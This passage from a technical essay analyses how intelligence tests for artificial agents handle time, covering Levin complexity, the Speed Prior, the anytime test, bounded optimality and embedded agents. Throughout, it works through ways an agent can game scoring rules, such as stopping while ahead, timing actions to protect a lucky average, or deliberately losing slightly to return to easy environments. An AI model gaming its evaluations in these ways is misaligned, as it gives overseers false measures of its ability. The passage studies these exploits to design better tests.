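A small calculation shows how a random agent could use this gap in the coin environment. It acts once after one second. If it loses, it continues fast and at random, and its average soon approaches zero. If it wins, its score still drops to zero at once, because n∗ is zero as soon as any time passes after a single interaction. A second action at 2 seconds makes the first reward count again. The agent then acts at 4, 12, 48 and 240 seconds, each time just before its score would fall back to zero. Between 48 and 240 seconds it has completed five interactions:

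| Test ends after | Rewards counted | Expected average after a first win |
|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds | 4 | 1/4 |
| 70 seconds | 3 | 1/3 |
| 100 seconds | 2 | 1/2 |
| 200 seconds | 1 | 1 |

The rewards after the first have an expected value of zero, so the expected average is 1 divided by the number of rewards counted. At 200 seconds, half of all such agents score 1 and the others score about 0, so the expected score is about 0.5. If the waits keep growing in the same way, the lucky agent will have acted only eight times by the end of the third hour. The expected score stays positive but depends on when the test ends.

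An agent that knew T could more easily keep a good average by stopping when it reached one, waiting, and taking one more action just before the end. With two interactions and t_last at 99 per cent of T, n∗ is 1.98 rounded down to 1, so only the first reward counts. The extra action restores the earlier score, whatever its own reward. The repair therefore depends on keeping T secret, as Hernández-Orallo's setting requires.

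He concludes that a test can reduce time modulation but can't eliminate it, and that a tester has to treat timing as part of an agent's behaviour. He adds that good timing can distinguish good agents from bad ones, since an agent needs to predict its rewards to know when waiting will help. That is reasonable where prediction takes skill, but in the coin environment the random agent only needs to check whether its first reward was positive.

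### Agents that need longer and longer to think

The repair also affects honest agents that need more time for each action as the test continues, perhaps because they have more history to consider. If an agent's n-th action comes at n³ seconds, the tester counts at least 7 of 10 interactions while the agent works on the eleventh, and at least 97 of 100 while it works on the hundred-and-first. The penalty is mild and shrinks as the agent continues.

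n∗ falls further between interactions when the time per decision grows exponentially. If the thinking time doubles at each step, the elapsed time slightly more than doubles between one action and the next. Hernández-Orallo says that n∗ then typically goes to zero between interactions, but the formula supports this only near the start. If the elapsed time triples at each step, n∗ drops to zero before the third interaction but is still at least four just before the thirteenth. In general, n∗ reaches zero only if the elapsed time grows by a factor of more than n before the next action.

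So an agent whose elapsed time triples while it thinks loses up to two thirds of its record, starting with its most recent rewards, which are usually a learner's best. If a learner earned 0 in each of its first six interactions and 1 in each of the next six, its ordinary average would be 0.5, but its repaired average would fall to 0 just before it acted again. Hernández-Orallo notes that an agent using a faster approximate method could get better rewards. Favouring speed may be sensible in a timed test, but a tester can't tell from the score whether an agent stopped acting to protect a lucky average or to solve a hard problem.

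### Are the twelve features the right ones?

To compare scoring rules, Hernández-Orallo asks twelve questions about each. The table gives his answers for five of the eight combinations he considers, with the questions rephrased so that "yes" is always the desirable answer:

| Feature | Total, reward-bounded | Total, balanced | Discounted, balanced | Average, balanced | Repaired average, balanced |
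|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random agents get a central score, preferably 0 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Their score doesn't depend on speed or test length | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A fast mediocre agent can't score well | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| It works at unlimited speeds | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A better, slower agent beats a worse, faster one | No | No | Depends | Yes | Yes |
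| The faster of two equally good agents scores higher | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First interactions matter as much as the rest | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The score is bounded | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It works when decisions take longer and longer | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| It resists stopping | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| It resists other timing policies | Yes | No | No | No | No |
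| It doesn't depend on the unit of time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The repaired average has eleven of the twelve features and the ordinary average has ten. The table leaves out three combinations, which use environments that are neither bounded nor balanced. The best of these uses the ordinary average and has eight features.

These counts give some problems more weight than others. The first two features get identical answers in all eight combinations, as do the third, fourth and ninth, so the table counts one advantage twice and another three times. Two of the features get a "yes" under every rule, so they can't help a tester choose. The ordinary and repaired averages differ only in resistance to stopping. A tester who expects no agent to stop on purpose has little reason to prefer the repaired average, and might reject it because it penalises slow thinkers.

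An average doesn't always give the faster of two equally good agents a higher score. The robot that always presses the first button averages 0.5 whether it presses three times a second or three hundred. Speed raises the average only if the agent learns, because a fast learner has more time to benefit from what it has learned. The repaired average treats early and late interactions equally only while the agent keeps acting, since a pause always removes the latest rewards first.

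The "no" for stopping under a balanced total is correct, but the coin environment doesn't show why, because stopping doesn't change the expected total there. Showing why requires an environment whose later rewards depend on earlier ones. Suppose the first reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the second always cancels it, and all later rewards are 0. A random agent's expected total is zero at every moment. An agent that stops after winning and continues after losing has an expected total of 0.5, because it either keeps its win or recovers its loss.

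The list also omits properties that matter in a test of intelligence, such as whether agents can explore without lowering their score and how much the score depends on luck in a test of realistic length. The theorems don't cover the effect of luck in such a test because they describe what happens as T grows without limit. The two-phase evaluation by Schaul and colleagues lets agents explore freely by ignoring rewards from a practice phase, but it then uses an ordinary average.

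### Stopping in a two-phase evaluation

The rules of the two-phase evaluation are enough to work out whether stopping raises an agent's score. After the agent switches to the evaluation phase, its score is its average reward per completed episode, so each episode acts like a coin toss. Suppose T is 100 seconds, each episode takes 4 seconds, and a random agent wins or loses 1 per episode with equal probability. The agent skips the practice phase, so it has time for 25 evaluation episodes.

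The exploit works if the environment waits for the agent. The agent plays until its total is positive, begins another episode and does nothing until T runs out. The unfinished episode doesn't count, because the agent has already completed at least one. Its expected score is about 0.535, by the same calculation as before, while an honest agent that wins three episodes out of four has an expected score of only 0.5. The practice phase doesn't prevent the exploit, since the agent can leave it immediately.

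If the environment moves on without waiting for the agent, a silent agent records a pass in each remaining episode, and all 25 episodes count however early it stopped acting. When a pass earns 0, about 85 per cent of the random agents finish with a total of 1 and an average of 1/25. The remaining 15 per cent never reach a positive total and average about −0.22. The expected score is zero because every agent's total is divided by 25.

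Passing may also be harmful. If passing leaves a car without a driver, and the car crashes and loses 1 each time, an agent that wins the first of 25 episodes and then passes on the rest scores (1 − 24)/25 = −0.92. If passing earns a positive reward, an agent can collect it from the start, so waiting for a lucky episode adds nothing to the expected score.

This protection requires episodes of fixed length. In a driving game that ends only at the destination or in a crash, an agent could finish one lucky trip and then drive slowly round a car park until time runs out. It keeps acting, but its second episode remains unfinished and doesn't count. The tester could prevent this by ending every episode after a set time and scoring it as it stands.

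Diminishing history would be a poor substitute in an environment that waits. Suppose the tester measured time from the start of the evaluation phase and applied the formula to completed episodes. An agent that practised until 4.5 seconds remained and then played one perfect episode would have n = 1 and t_last/T = 4/4.5. Its n∗ would be 0.89 rounded down to 0, so its score would be zero.

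## Charging for the environment's time and lengthening the test

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that environments reply at once. Υ doesn't guarantee this, because a short program can run for a very long time. An environment that counts to 10^18 before every reply needs a description only slightly longer than one that replies immediately, so the two get almost the same weight, 2^(−K). On a machine that executes a billion steps a second, each reply would take more than 30 years. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* notes that for certain strings, many of the shortest programs have running times that exceed any computable bound.

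A fixed time budget doesn't help when the environment takes decades to compute. If the environment's computation counts toward the budget, time runs out before any agent earns a reward. If it doesn't count, the tester has to wait for decades. A practical test therefore has to limit the environment's computation as well as the agent's.

### Levin complexity

The usual remedy is Levin complexity, written Kt, which Legg and Hutter also suggested for practical tests. It adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

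Kt(x) = min { l(p) + log₂ t(p, x) },

where the minimum runs over all programs p that output x, l(p) is the length in bits, and t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes. A program of 100 bits that takes 2^20 steps (about a million) costs 100 + 20 = 120. Doubling the running time adds 1 to the cost, and so does one more bit of length. A longer program can therefore win by being faster. If the only other program for x has 110 bits and takes 2^5 steps, it costs 115, so K(x) is 100 but Kt(x) is 115.

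Weighting environments by Levin complexity divides each environment's weight by its running time, since 2^(−Kt) equals 2^(−l)/t. The ratio v/c also divides by time, but a hyperactive agent gains nothing from the Levin weights, because the tester sets them before the test and uses the same ones for every agent.

Unlike K, Kt is computable. Once someone has found a program whose length in bits plus the base-2 log of its running time is 120, any program with a lower total must have fewer than 120 bits and finish within a known number of steps, so the search eventually ends. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) describes an algorithm called FAST that works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of length l ≤ i for 2^(i−l) steps. The 100-bit program gets 2^20 steps in phase 120 and finishes in that phase.

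Hernández-Orallo and Dowe warn that a computable quantity can still take a very long time to compute. Phase 120 can take around 2^120 steps, or about 40 billion years on a machine that executes a billion billion steps a second.

Schaul and colleagues avoid searching for the shortest description by using the length of whatever description the tester has. They add the logarithm of the environment's expected computation time for one episode. That time can depend on what the agent does, since a physical simulation has more to compute when the agent jumps into a liquid than when it stands still. They therefore measure it with an agent that acts at random, and argue that the agent's actions matter relatively less in more complex environments. However, a random agent might never reach a game's later levels. If those levels need much more computation, the game would get too much weight and run for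 longer than the tester planned.

### The Speed Prior

Schmidhuber's Speed Prior assigns probabilities to possible outcomes before any evidence comes in, and it favours outcomes that a program can compute quickly, whereas the weights in Υ favour those with short descriptions. *The New AI* derives the Speed Prior from the postulate that all the outcomes no method can compute within t steps have a combined probability of at most a constant divided by t.

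*Algorithmic Theories of Everything* names Levin complexity as the measure of simplicity that belongs to this prior. The exchange rate between length and time is different, however, as one can work out from the formula in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−i) · Σ 2^(−l(p)),

where the first sum runs over all phases i of FAST and the second over the programs that output x in phase i. The 100-bit program first appears in phase 120 and then in every later phase, so it contributes 2^(−100) · (2^(−120) + 2^(−121) + …), which is 2^(−219). In general, a program contributes 2 · 2^(−2l)/t. One bit of length therefore offsets a fourfold increase in time, compared with a doubling under Kt. A program with 90 bits and 2^30 steps also has a Levin cost of 120, but it contributes 1,024 times as much to the Speed Prior.

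Schaul and colleagues mention that one could redefine Υ with the Speed Prior. Hibbard, in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, suggests replacing K with Levin complexity Kt, but his own measure treats an environment's resources as a source of difficulty. In one version, the agent plays a guessing game against every environment with at most m internal states and must learn to predict each without error. Its score is the largest m for which it succeeds. An agent therefore scores higher by beating environments with more resources, whereas under Kt a slow environment gets little weight. Hibbard also records how many interactions the agent needed, but sets no limit on its computation time. He calls Goertzel's division by resources interesting and argues that a measure without it is still useful.

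### The longest wait

Kt suits a program that prints a string and stops, but the environments in Υ never stop. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe consider using the average time per interaction, and object that it may not settle on any value and that individual waits could still vary greatly. They use the longest wait instead:

Ktmax(μ, n) = min { l(p) + log₂ (longest response time in the first n interactions) },

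where the minimum runs over programs for the environment and the longest response time covers every possible sequence of actions. The limit n is necessary because some environments slow down for ever. If the i-th reply depends on whether i is a prime number, replies take longer and longer, and without a limit Ktmax would be infinite.

Here are three environments with 100-bit descriptions, each running for 1,000 interactions (about 2^10). The figures assume that no better program exists for any of them, and that an episode for the formula by Schaul and colleagues lasts all 1,000 interactions:

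| Steps per reply | Ktmax | Length plus log of total time |
|---|---|---|
| Always 2^10 | 110 | 120 |
| Always 2^20 | 120 | 130 |
| 2^30 once, otherwise 2^10 | 130 | 130 |

The total time matters more than the longest wait if the tester has a limited number of processor hours, but less if the agent is an ape that may lose interest.

Ktmax also limits how long a reply can take. An environment with a Ktmax of 40 and a description of at least 10 bits can use at most 2^30 steps per reply, which is about a second at a billion steps a second. With a Ktmax of 50, a reply could take 18 minutes. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect replies to seem immediate at the levels their test will reach. That is plausible for people taking the test at low levels, but a delay of a few thousand steps is long for a program that acts every microsecond.

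### Computation in the difficulty of a task

Levin complexity (Kt) can also measure how hard a task is to solve. The C-test, an earlier intelligence test by Hernández-Orallo, asks for the next letter in a series. The series a, d, g, j (answer m) has a Kt of 9, and the series c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d (answer d) has a Kt of 14. Kt works as a measure of difficulty here because a program that generates the series also solves the task.

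In an interactive task, the environment and the solution are different programs, and a complex environment can be easy. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) therefore defines difficulty as the length of the shortest acceptable policy, meaning one whose expected score reaches a chosen threshold. *C-tests revisited* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) keeps this definition. Both papers also discuss a version that adds the logarithm of a policy's expected number of steps to its length and takes the smallest total among acceptable policies.

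Suppose a lock has 30 switches, only one arbitrary setting opens it, and the reward is the same however long the agent takes. A policy that tries every setting might need 12 bits and 2^30 steps, while a policy that contains the right setting might need 40 bits and 2^5 steps. If only length counts, the difficulty is 12, and the hundreds of millions of attempts are left out. If we add the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps, the totals are 42 and 45, so the difficulty is 42. If the right setting is "all switches up", a policy of perhaps 15 bits and 2^5 steps can open the lock, so the difficulty falls to 20.

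The test doesn't penalize an agent for the steps it uses, so one that wastes 2^50 steps on opening the lock gets the same credit as one that opens it at once. The steps of the least demanding acceptable policy determine only the task's difficulty, which in turn determines how much the task may count. A hyperactive agent therefore can't raise its score by using less computation per action.

When steps count toward difficulty, however, an agent's success rates can add up to infinity. If difficulty is program length alone, an agent with an 80-bit program can't succeed at any task with a difficulty above 80, since its own program would be a shorter solution. The tester can therefore add up its success rates over all difficulties without weighting them. When steps also count, the 12-bit search still opens locks of every size, although each switch raises the difficulty, so the sum is infinite.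 Hernández-Orallo suggests giving high difficulties less weight, testing only a limited range of them, or limiting the agent's steps. The last option brings back the fixed budget. With a limit of 2^40 steps, for example, the search fails beyond a difficulty of about 52.

### Doubling the budget

The ranking of two agents can depend on T, so a test that uses several budgets avoids staking everything on one. Schaul and colleagues let the budget grow in rounds. Round i tests 2^i environments, half of them with a budget of T₀, a quarter with 2T₀ and so on, with one at 2^i · T₀:

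| Round | T₀ | 2T₀ | 4T₀ | 8T₀ | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | | | T₀ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | | | 3T₀ |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | | 8T₀ |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 20T₀ |
| All | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 32T₀ |

After round 3, every budget has used the same total time, 8T₀. But the final score is an average over environments, so more than half of it comes from the shortest budget. Schaul and colleagues state that this schedule is equivalent to including T in an environment's complexity.

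The schedule penalises slowness heavily. An agent that needs 4T₀ to earn any reward scores zero in 12 of the 15 environments. As the test continues, the share of environments in which it can earn reward approaches one quarter. For an agent that needs 1,024T₀, the share approaches 1 in 1,024. In the long run, a slow agent's score is roughly its average reward multiplied by T₀ and divided by the time it needs. This is the ratio v/c with a cap, since an agent that needs less than T₀ can already earn reward in every environment. The cap stops a random agent from raising its score without limit by running faster. However, T₀ is arbitrary, and a longer test doesn't reduce its influence.

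### A test that starts at one microsecond

The anytime test by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe adapts the difficulty as well as the time. It works as follows:

1. Set the time τ to one microsecond and the complexity level ξ to 1.
2. Choose a balanced environment that the agent hasn't met, with a complexity between ξ − 1 and ξ. If none is left, raise ξ by 1 and look again.
3. Let the agent act until τ runs out, and record its reward R.
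4. Change ξ to ξ + ξ · R/2, and multiply τ by 1.5.
5. Return to step 2 until someone stops the test. The score is the average of all the R values.

A reward of 1 raises the level by half, a reward of −1 halves it, and a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged. Making the change proportional to R discourages a form of cheating. If any negative reward lowered the level by a full step, an agent could earn 1 in an easy environment, deliberately earn −0.01 in the next one and return to easy environments, averaging about 0.5. Under the actual rule, it needs a reward of −2/3 to undo a reward of 1, which lowers its average to 1/6. With a suitable mixture of 1 and −1, it could average about 0.26. The cheating also ends when the easy environments run out, because the agent never meets the same one twice.

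The round length τ grows quickly. It first exceeds one second after 35 increases, when it is 1.5^35 microseconds, or about 1.46 seconds. All earlier rounds together take about twice as long as the current one, so the first 35 rounds take 2.9 seconds. After an hour, the agent has completed 52 rounds, and the next lasts 24 minutes.

A person who needs a second per action can't act in any of the first 35 rounds, and scores zero in each. The table gives the share of completed rounds that allow at least one action, which is also the highest score an agent could get if its reward were 1 in each of them:

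| Time per action | After an hour (52 rounds) | After a day (60) | After a year (74) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 microsecond | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 millisecond | 65% | 70% | 76% |
| 1 second | 33% | 42% | 53% |
| 1 minute | 13% | 25% | 39% |

An agent that becomes a thousand times slower loses about 17 rounds, whatever its original speed, so the penalty grows with the logarithm of the time per action. In a one-hour test, acting a million times as fast as a person multiplies the score by at most about three. A dull program that averages 0.05 in every round scores 0.05, while the person could score up to 0.33. In a three-second test, the dull program would win, because the person would have no time to act.

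Hernández-Orallo and Dowe correctly say that speed matters less the longer the test lasts, but its effect fades extremely slowly. Raising the person's maximum to 90 per cent would take about 350 rounds, or around 10^56 seconds.

The starting time also affects scores. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention the Planck time, about 10^(−43) seconds, as the smallest possible choice. Starting there would add about 210 rounds in which no known agent could act, and cut every score in a one-hour test to about a fifth. Starting at one second would remove most of the penalty for thinking at human speed. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe allow testers who know something about the agent to change the starting values, but scores from different starting values aren't comparable.

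### Which average the test uses

The definition is ambiguous about R. Its symbol is a capital V, which elsewhere in the article means cumulative reward, but the comment beside it reads "average reward until time-out τ stops". R must be the average, because if it were the total, a fast agent with a total of −1,000 would get a negative complexity level in step 4.

That leaves the ordinary average and the average with diminishing history, which excludes the latest rewards of an agent that has stopped acting. The wording and part of the notation match the average with diminishing history, but the algorithm doesn't specify it.

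If R is the ordinary average, stopping while ahead works in every round. If every environment is like the earlier coin-tossing one, a random agent that acts once a microsecond and stops when first ahead has an expected score of about 0.53 after an hour. A flawless agent that needs a second per action scores less, at most 0.33.

Diminishing history would stop this simple version, but not an agent that knows when its time will run out and takes one more action near the end. Each environment in this test lasts 1.5 times as long as the one before, so an agent can predict the end of each round even if the tester keeps the end of the whole test secret. A tester could make these endings harder to predict by randomly varying the length of each round.

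### Expected results for three kinds of agent

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give a table of results that they expect from their test. They call it "figurative", and it contains no measurements:

| Agent | Stopped after microseconds | Stopped after several minutes | Never stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast, random | Score 0, level above 0 | Score 0, level far above 0 | Score 0, level infinite |
| Slow, intelligent (such as a human) | Score 0, level 0 | Score and level above 0 | Score above 0, level infinite |
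| Very fast, superintelligent | Score above 0, level far above 0 | Score above 0, level far above 0 | Score above 0, level infinite |

The random agent scores zero because the environments are balanced, as long as it doesn't time its actions. Its high level after several minutes is harder to explain. Every agent meets one environment per round, so a fast agent doesn't finish the easy ones sooner than a slow one, and its expected rewards don't raise the level.

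The positive scores in the last column depend on the hypothesis that a competent agent can keep earning positive rewards as the level rises. The level keeps rising while rewards are positive, so an agent that reached its limit would hover around that level with rewards close to zero, and its average would sink towards zero as the test went on. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect the hypothesis to hold because very complex environments also contain simple patterns that a competent agent can use. They leave open whether it holds when Ktmax determines which environments appear.

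### Telling slow agents from unintelligent ones

A low score on the timed test could mean that an agent is either slow or unintelligent. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest following the timed test with a version that counts interactions and ignores time. The number of interactions starts at 1 and grows by half each round, rounded up, giving 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 and so on. A bad result on the timed test and a very good one on the untimed test would indicate a slow but intelligent agent.

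Twenty rounds of the second test contain 10,776 interactions, which take 11 milliseconds at one per microsecond, three hours at one per second, and more than a year at one per hour. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also suggest using the record of rewards and times from the timed test to calculate separate scores for ability and speed, but they give no formula.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, find that the anytime test adapts how long an agent has to work, but not how long information stays visible. They cite Ayumu, a chimpanzee who can note the positions of the numbers 1 to 9 in 60 milliseconds, a time in which many people struggle to register even one. A fixed display time could therefore make either species look less able than it is.

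They propose trying many combinations of timing and resolution and scoring each agent on the combination that suits it best. In principle, this removes the penalty for slowness without rewarding speed. But in a test of limited length, the best result is partly luck. If a random agent's score varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of 100 independent scores will be about 0.25 on average. A tester could correct for this by retesting the agent at the chosen settings and counting only the new result.

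## Environments that do not wait, and agents computed inside them

In the tests described so far, a tester measures the agent's time and decides how it affects the score. Another approach is to use an environment that keeps changing while the agent thinks, so that slowness lowers the reward directly and no such rule is needed. For example, a chess player who thinks too long loses on time, and a driver may crash. Slowness has the same effect in the two-phase evaluation when the environment continues without waiting for the agent.

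### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) look for a standard of rational behaviour that a real machine can meet. A perfectly rational agent would take the best action at every instant, which is impossible because choosing takes time. A weaker standard requires only that the agent eventually finds the action that was best when it started thinking, but a chess program could meet it and still take 10^50 times too long over a move. One could also require the agent to choose its computations optimally, but that choice takes computation too and is often harder than the original problem.

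Their alternative, bounded optimality, applies to whole programs instead of single decisions. Time passes in equal steps. In each step, a machine M executes a finite number of a program's instructions and produces an action, which is a null action if the program is still thinking. The environment moves to its next state either way. The designer assigns a utility, which is a number, to the whole history of the environment's states. V(l, M, E) is the utility that program l achieves on machine M, averaged over a set E of environments with given probabilities. A program is bounded-optimal if it is

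l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E),

where the maximum runs over all programs that M can run. Such a program always exists for a computer with finite memory. A personal computer with 8 megabytes can hold an enormous but finite number of programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess.

Unlike Υ, this definition distinguishes two agents that choose the same actions at different speeds, because the slower one produces more null actions. It therefore needs no separate term for resources.

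One of their examples is a machine that reads the addresses on letters and sends each letter to a bin. The machine jams if it hasn't dealt with a letter when the next one arrives. In a numerical example, they describe three decision rules by their running time and their quality, which is the reward each expects if its answer comes in time. The table adds what each rule earns on its own under three kinds of deadline:

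| Rule | Quality | Running time | Deadline at 6 seconds | Deadline at 8 seconds | Unknown deadline within 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | 0.2 | 2 seconds | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 5 seconds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Careful | 0.7 | 7 seconds | 0 | 0.7 | 0.21 |

In the last column, the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment. The middling rule beats the careful one in that column and under the six-second deadline. A deadline can separate the rules even though they all have the same ratio v/c, a quality of 0.1 per second.

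Russell and Subramanian prove that for a known deadline, the best program in this simple setting is the single best rule that finishes in time. If every second instead lowers the quality of an answer by a fixed amount, the best program is the rule with the highest quality after that deduction. With an unknown deadline, a program can run several rules in sequence and use the best answer it has when time runs out. Running all three from rough to careful earns 0.25, which is no better than the middling rule alone.

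They treat each letter as a separate episode and state that a program with a higher expected utility per episode also does better over the whole series. This holds if both programs face the same number of episodes. Suppose a letter arrives every 10 seconds, and a random rule picks one of 100 bins in a millisecond. In an hour, the careful rule earns 252 from 360 letters and the random rule earns 3.6. If a new letter instead arrives as soon as the machine finishes the last one, the careful rule earns about 360, while the random rule handles 3.6 million letters and earns 36,000.

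Bounded optimality allows this exploit, because by its standard random sorting is the better program for the second machine unless the designer also penalizes misrouted letters.

### What speed can still gain

The two letter sorters differ in whether the environment or the agent sets the pace. Suppose an environment advances once every Δ seconds and accepts at most one action per step. A test of length T then has T/Δ steps. An agent that needs c seconds per action can act in every step if c is no greater than Δ. Otherwise it acts in one step out of k, where k is c/Δ rounded up. If missed steps give no reward and its actions are still suitable when they arrive, its total reward is

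v · T/(kΔ).

A random agent that averages v₀ earns at most v₀ · T/Δ, however fast it is, so it beats the competent agent only if k is greater than v/v₀. If the competent agent averages 0.8 and the random agent 0.01, k must exceed 80. In an environment that advances once a second, the random agent gains nothing by speeding up from a millisecond to a microsecond per action, and the competent agent can take up to 80 seconds per action without scoring lower than the random agent.

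The environment effectively multiplies the average reward by a weight that is 1 for c up to Δ and then falls roughly as Δ/c. But this assumes that missed steps are harmless. If a car crashes when nobody steers it, a driver who misses a single step may lose everything.

Many environments let the agent act at its own pace. A combination lock doesn't change while the agent thinks, and it responds to as many attempts per second as the agent can make. A measure that covers every computable environment includes such locks, so a fast random agent can still use them to raise its score if the tester adds up the rewards without capping them.

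### An environment that can change at every step of the agent's program

*A Measure of Real-Time Intelligence* (Gavane, 2014) proposes a measure for reinforcement-learning agents whose environment can change at any step of the agent's execution. If an agent executes a trillion steps before its next action, the environment can change up to a trillion times. Gavane considers the measure more general than both Υ and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's anytime test, and sees it as a major advantage that the agent's computational complexity affects the score in a natural way.

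The clock counts the agent's own steps, so a faster processor alone doesn't help a random agent. But a random agent can act at every step, while a competent one might act only at every thousandth, so the exploit can still work in an environment that rewards each attempt. If the environment gives rewards on its own schedule, the competent agent may still lose, but only because it missed chances to act.

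Gavane shows that some agents come arbitrarily close to the theoretical maximum, even though the environment doesn't wait while they think. Under Υ, the weights and the cap on total reward mean that a finite number of environments and interactions accounts for nearly the whole score. Someone could therefore calculate good responses in advance and store them in a table for the agent to look up. If the same holds in a real-time measure, an agent could score near the maximum by looking up responses instead of working them out quickly.

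Gavane also shows that an agent's intelligence depends on how much it can process in parallel. Suppose a ball moves between two cells at every step, pressing the button for its current cell earns 1, and an agent needs four steps to turn an observation into an action. With one processor, it acts at every fourth step. With four processors that start one step apart, it acts at every step, though always on an observation that is four steps old:

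| Agent | Ball alternates between the cells | Ball chooses a cell at random |
|---|---|---|
| One processor | 0.25 per step | 0.125 per step |
| Four processors | 1 per step | 0.5 per step |
| Random choice at every step | 0.5 per step | 0.5 per step |

If the ball alternates, it is back in the same cell after four steps, so the old observation is still correct. The agent with four processors then earns the maximum score, while the agent with one processor makes no mistakes but still scores lower than random choice. If the ball moves at random, the old observation is useless and the agent with four processors does no better than guessing.

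More processors therefore let an agent act more often, but its information is still out of date. If the test limited total instructions, the four processors would use up the budget four times as fast and would have no such advantage.

### Agents that the environment computes

In all of these settings, the agent's computer is outside the environment, where nothing can damage it. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, object that this makes the agent immortal and gives it resources that don't depend on the world it lives in. In their alternative, space-time embedded intelligence, the environment both stores and runs the agent.

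They reach their definition in three steps:

1. They combine Υ with bounded optimality. The agent gets a fixed number of computation steps per interaction and a fixed number of bits for its program and memory. If it doesn't finish in time, a default output replaces its own. It may also rewrite its program.
2. They let the environment read and change the agent's program and memory, while a separate computer still runs the agent.
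3. They remove the separate computer. The environment now computes the agent, so it determines how much computation the agent gets, and the time limit disappears from the formula.

The best agent is then the initial program π₁, of at most l̃ bits, with the highest value V(π₁), where

V(π_{<t}) = Σ ρ(π_t | π_{<t}) · [γ_t · u(π_{1:t}) + V(π_{1:t})].

The sum runs over everything the agent could become at step t. The symbols have these meanings:

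- π_t is the content of the agent's part of the environment at step t, π_{<t} is the sequence of contents before that step, and π_{1:t} is the sequence up to and including it;
- ρ(π_t | π_{<t}) is the probability that the environment turns the agent into π_t, given that sequence;
- u(π_{1:t}) is the utility of the history so far, between 0 and 1;
- γ_t is the weight of step t, and all the weights add up to 1.

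Orseau and Ring follow Legg and Hutter in scoring an agent by its expected success and in allowing ρ to be a weighted mixture of all computable environments. They use a utility function instead of a reward signal. They take the idea of choosing the best program under limited resources from Russell, but here the environment sets the limits.

The formula contains no separate actions or observations, because the environment can read and write the agent's memory directly. The limit l̃ applies only to the length of the initial program. Without this limit, the best program might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret l̃ as the number of bits that programmers are prepared to write.

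They illustrate the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between live and dead according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and the utility is 1 as long as a pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may destroy the heart.

Suppose the first hundred steps each have a weight of 1/100 and a glider will destroy the heart after ten steps unless the agent moves out of the way. An agent that needs 20 steps to work out where to go has a value of 0.10. One that moves at once in a random direction, and escapes half the time, has a value of 0.55. An agent that works out the right direction in eight steps has a value of 1.

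A random agent can therefore do better here than one that thinks slowly, but it gains nothing by acting faster. The heart earns at most 1/100 per step however often the agent moves, and the agent can't run faster than the grid because the grid computes it.

A different utility function could reintroduce the exploit in another form. Orseau and Ring mention one that rewards maximizing the number of live cells in the whole environment. Some Game of Life patterns grow without limit, so a pattern that spread blindly could do well by copying itself, much as the hyperactive agent does well by repeating itself.

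Embedding also makes it harder to find an agent that does well everywhere, because an environment that can read an agent's program can single that agent out. For every reinforcement-learning agent, Orseau and Ring describe an environment that always gives that agent 0 and every other agent 1. So no agent can eventually match all others in every environment, and the ranking depends on which environments ρ makes likely. They acknowledge that we know too little about ρ, and that their framework may be a step backward from Russell's for specialised AI because it hides the agent's actions and makes them harder to reason about.

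### The ratio between two clocks

These definitions avoid an explicit time budget but arguably contain a hidden one. How much an agent can think before the environment changes depends on its speed relative to the environment's. If the letter sorter's processor becomes 20 per cent faster, the careful rule takes 5.8 seconds instead of seven, meets the six-second deadline and moves from last place to first. Specifying the machine and when the letters arrive therefore sets a time budget. An extremely slow environment gives every agent as much time as it needs, while in an extremely fast one nearly every agent can only pass.

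Orseau and Ring address this in the third step of their construction, where the environment determines the agent's computation. This moves the choice of ratio into ρ. If ρ covers all computable environments, it averages over many ratios, but it must assign each a weight, and the idea of intelligence doesn't determine those weights.

They suggest biasing ρ with everything people know about the real world. That is a better answer, because the physical world does set some of these ratios. A falling cup takes the same time to reach the floor no matter who is trying to catch it. For an agent that has to work in this world, the ratio is a fact about its task. The objection still applies to a measure meant to cover every possible world.

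Russell and Subramanian define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which generalises the idea of an optimal algorithm from complexity theory. They construct programs that meet this standard under any real-time constraints, so a designer can use one without knowing the deadline. But a tester who wants to compare two programs still has to choose a deadline.

### Language models in games that keep moving

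Experiments with language models show how strongly the ratio can affect a ranking. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built three games that continue while a model reasons:

- In Freeway, the player crosses lanes of traffic and returns to the start after being hit.
- In Snake, the player steers a growing snake towards apples that soon disappear.
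- In Overcooked, the player prepares soup with a partner that follows its own script.

The games advance one step after every 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. If the model hasn't chosen an action by then, the game applies a default. The player keeps moving in the same direction in Freeway and Snake, and stands still in Overcooked. Each game lasts at most 100 steps.

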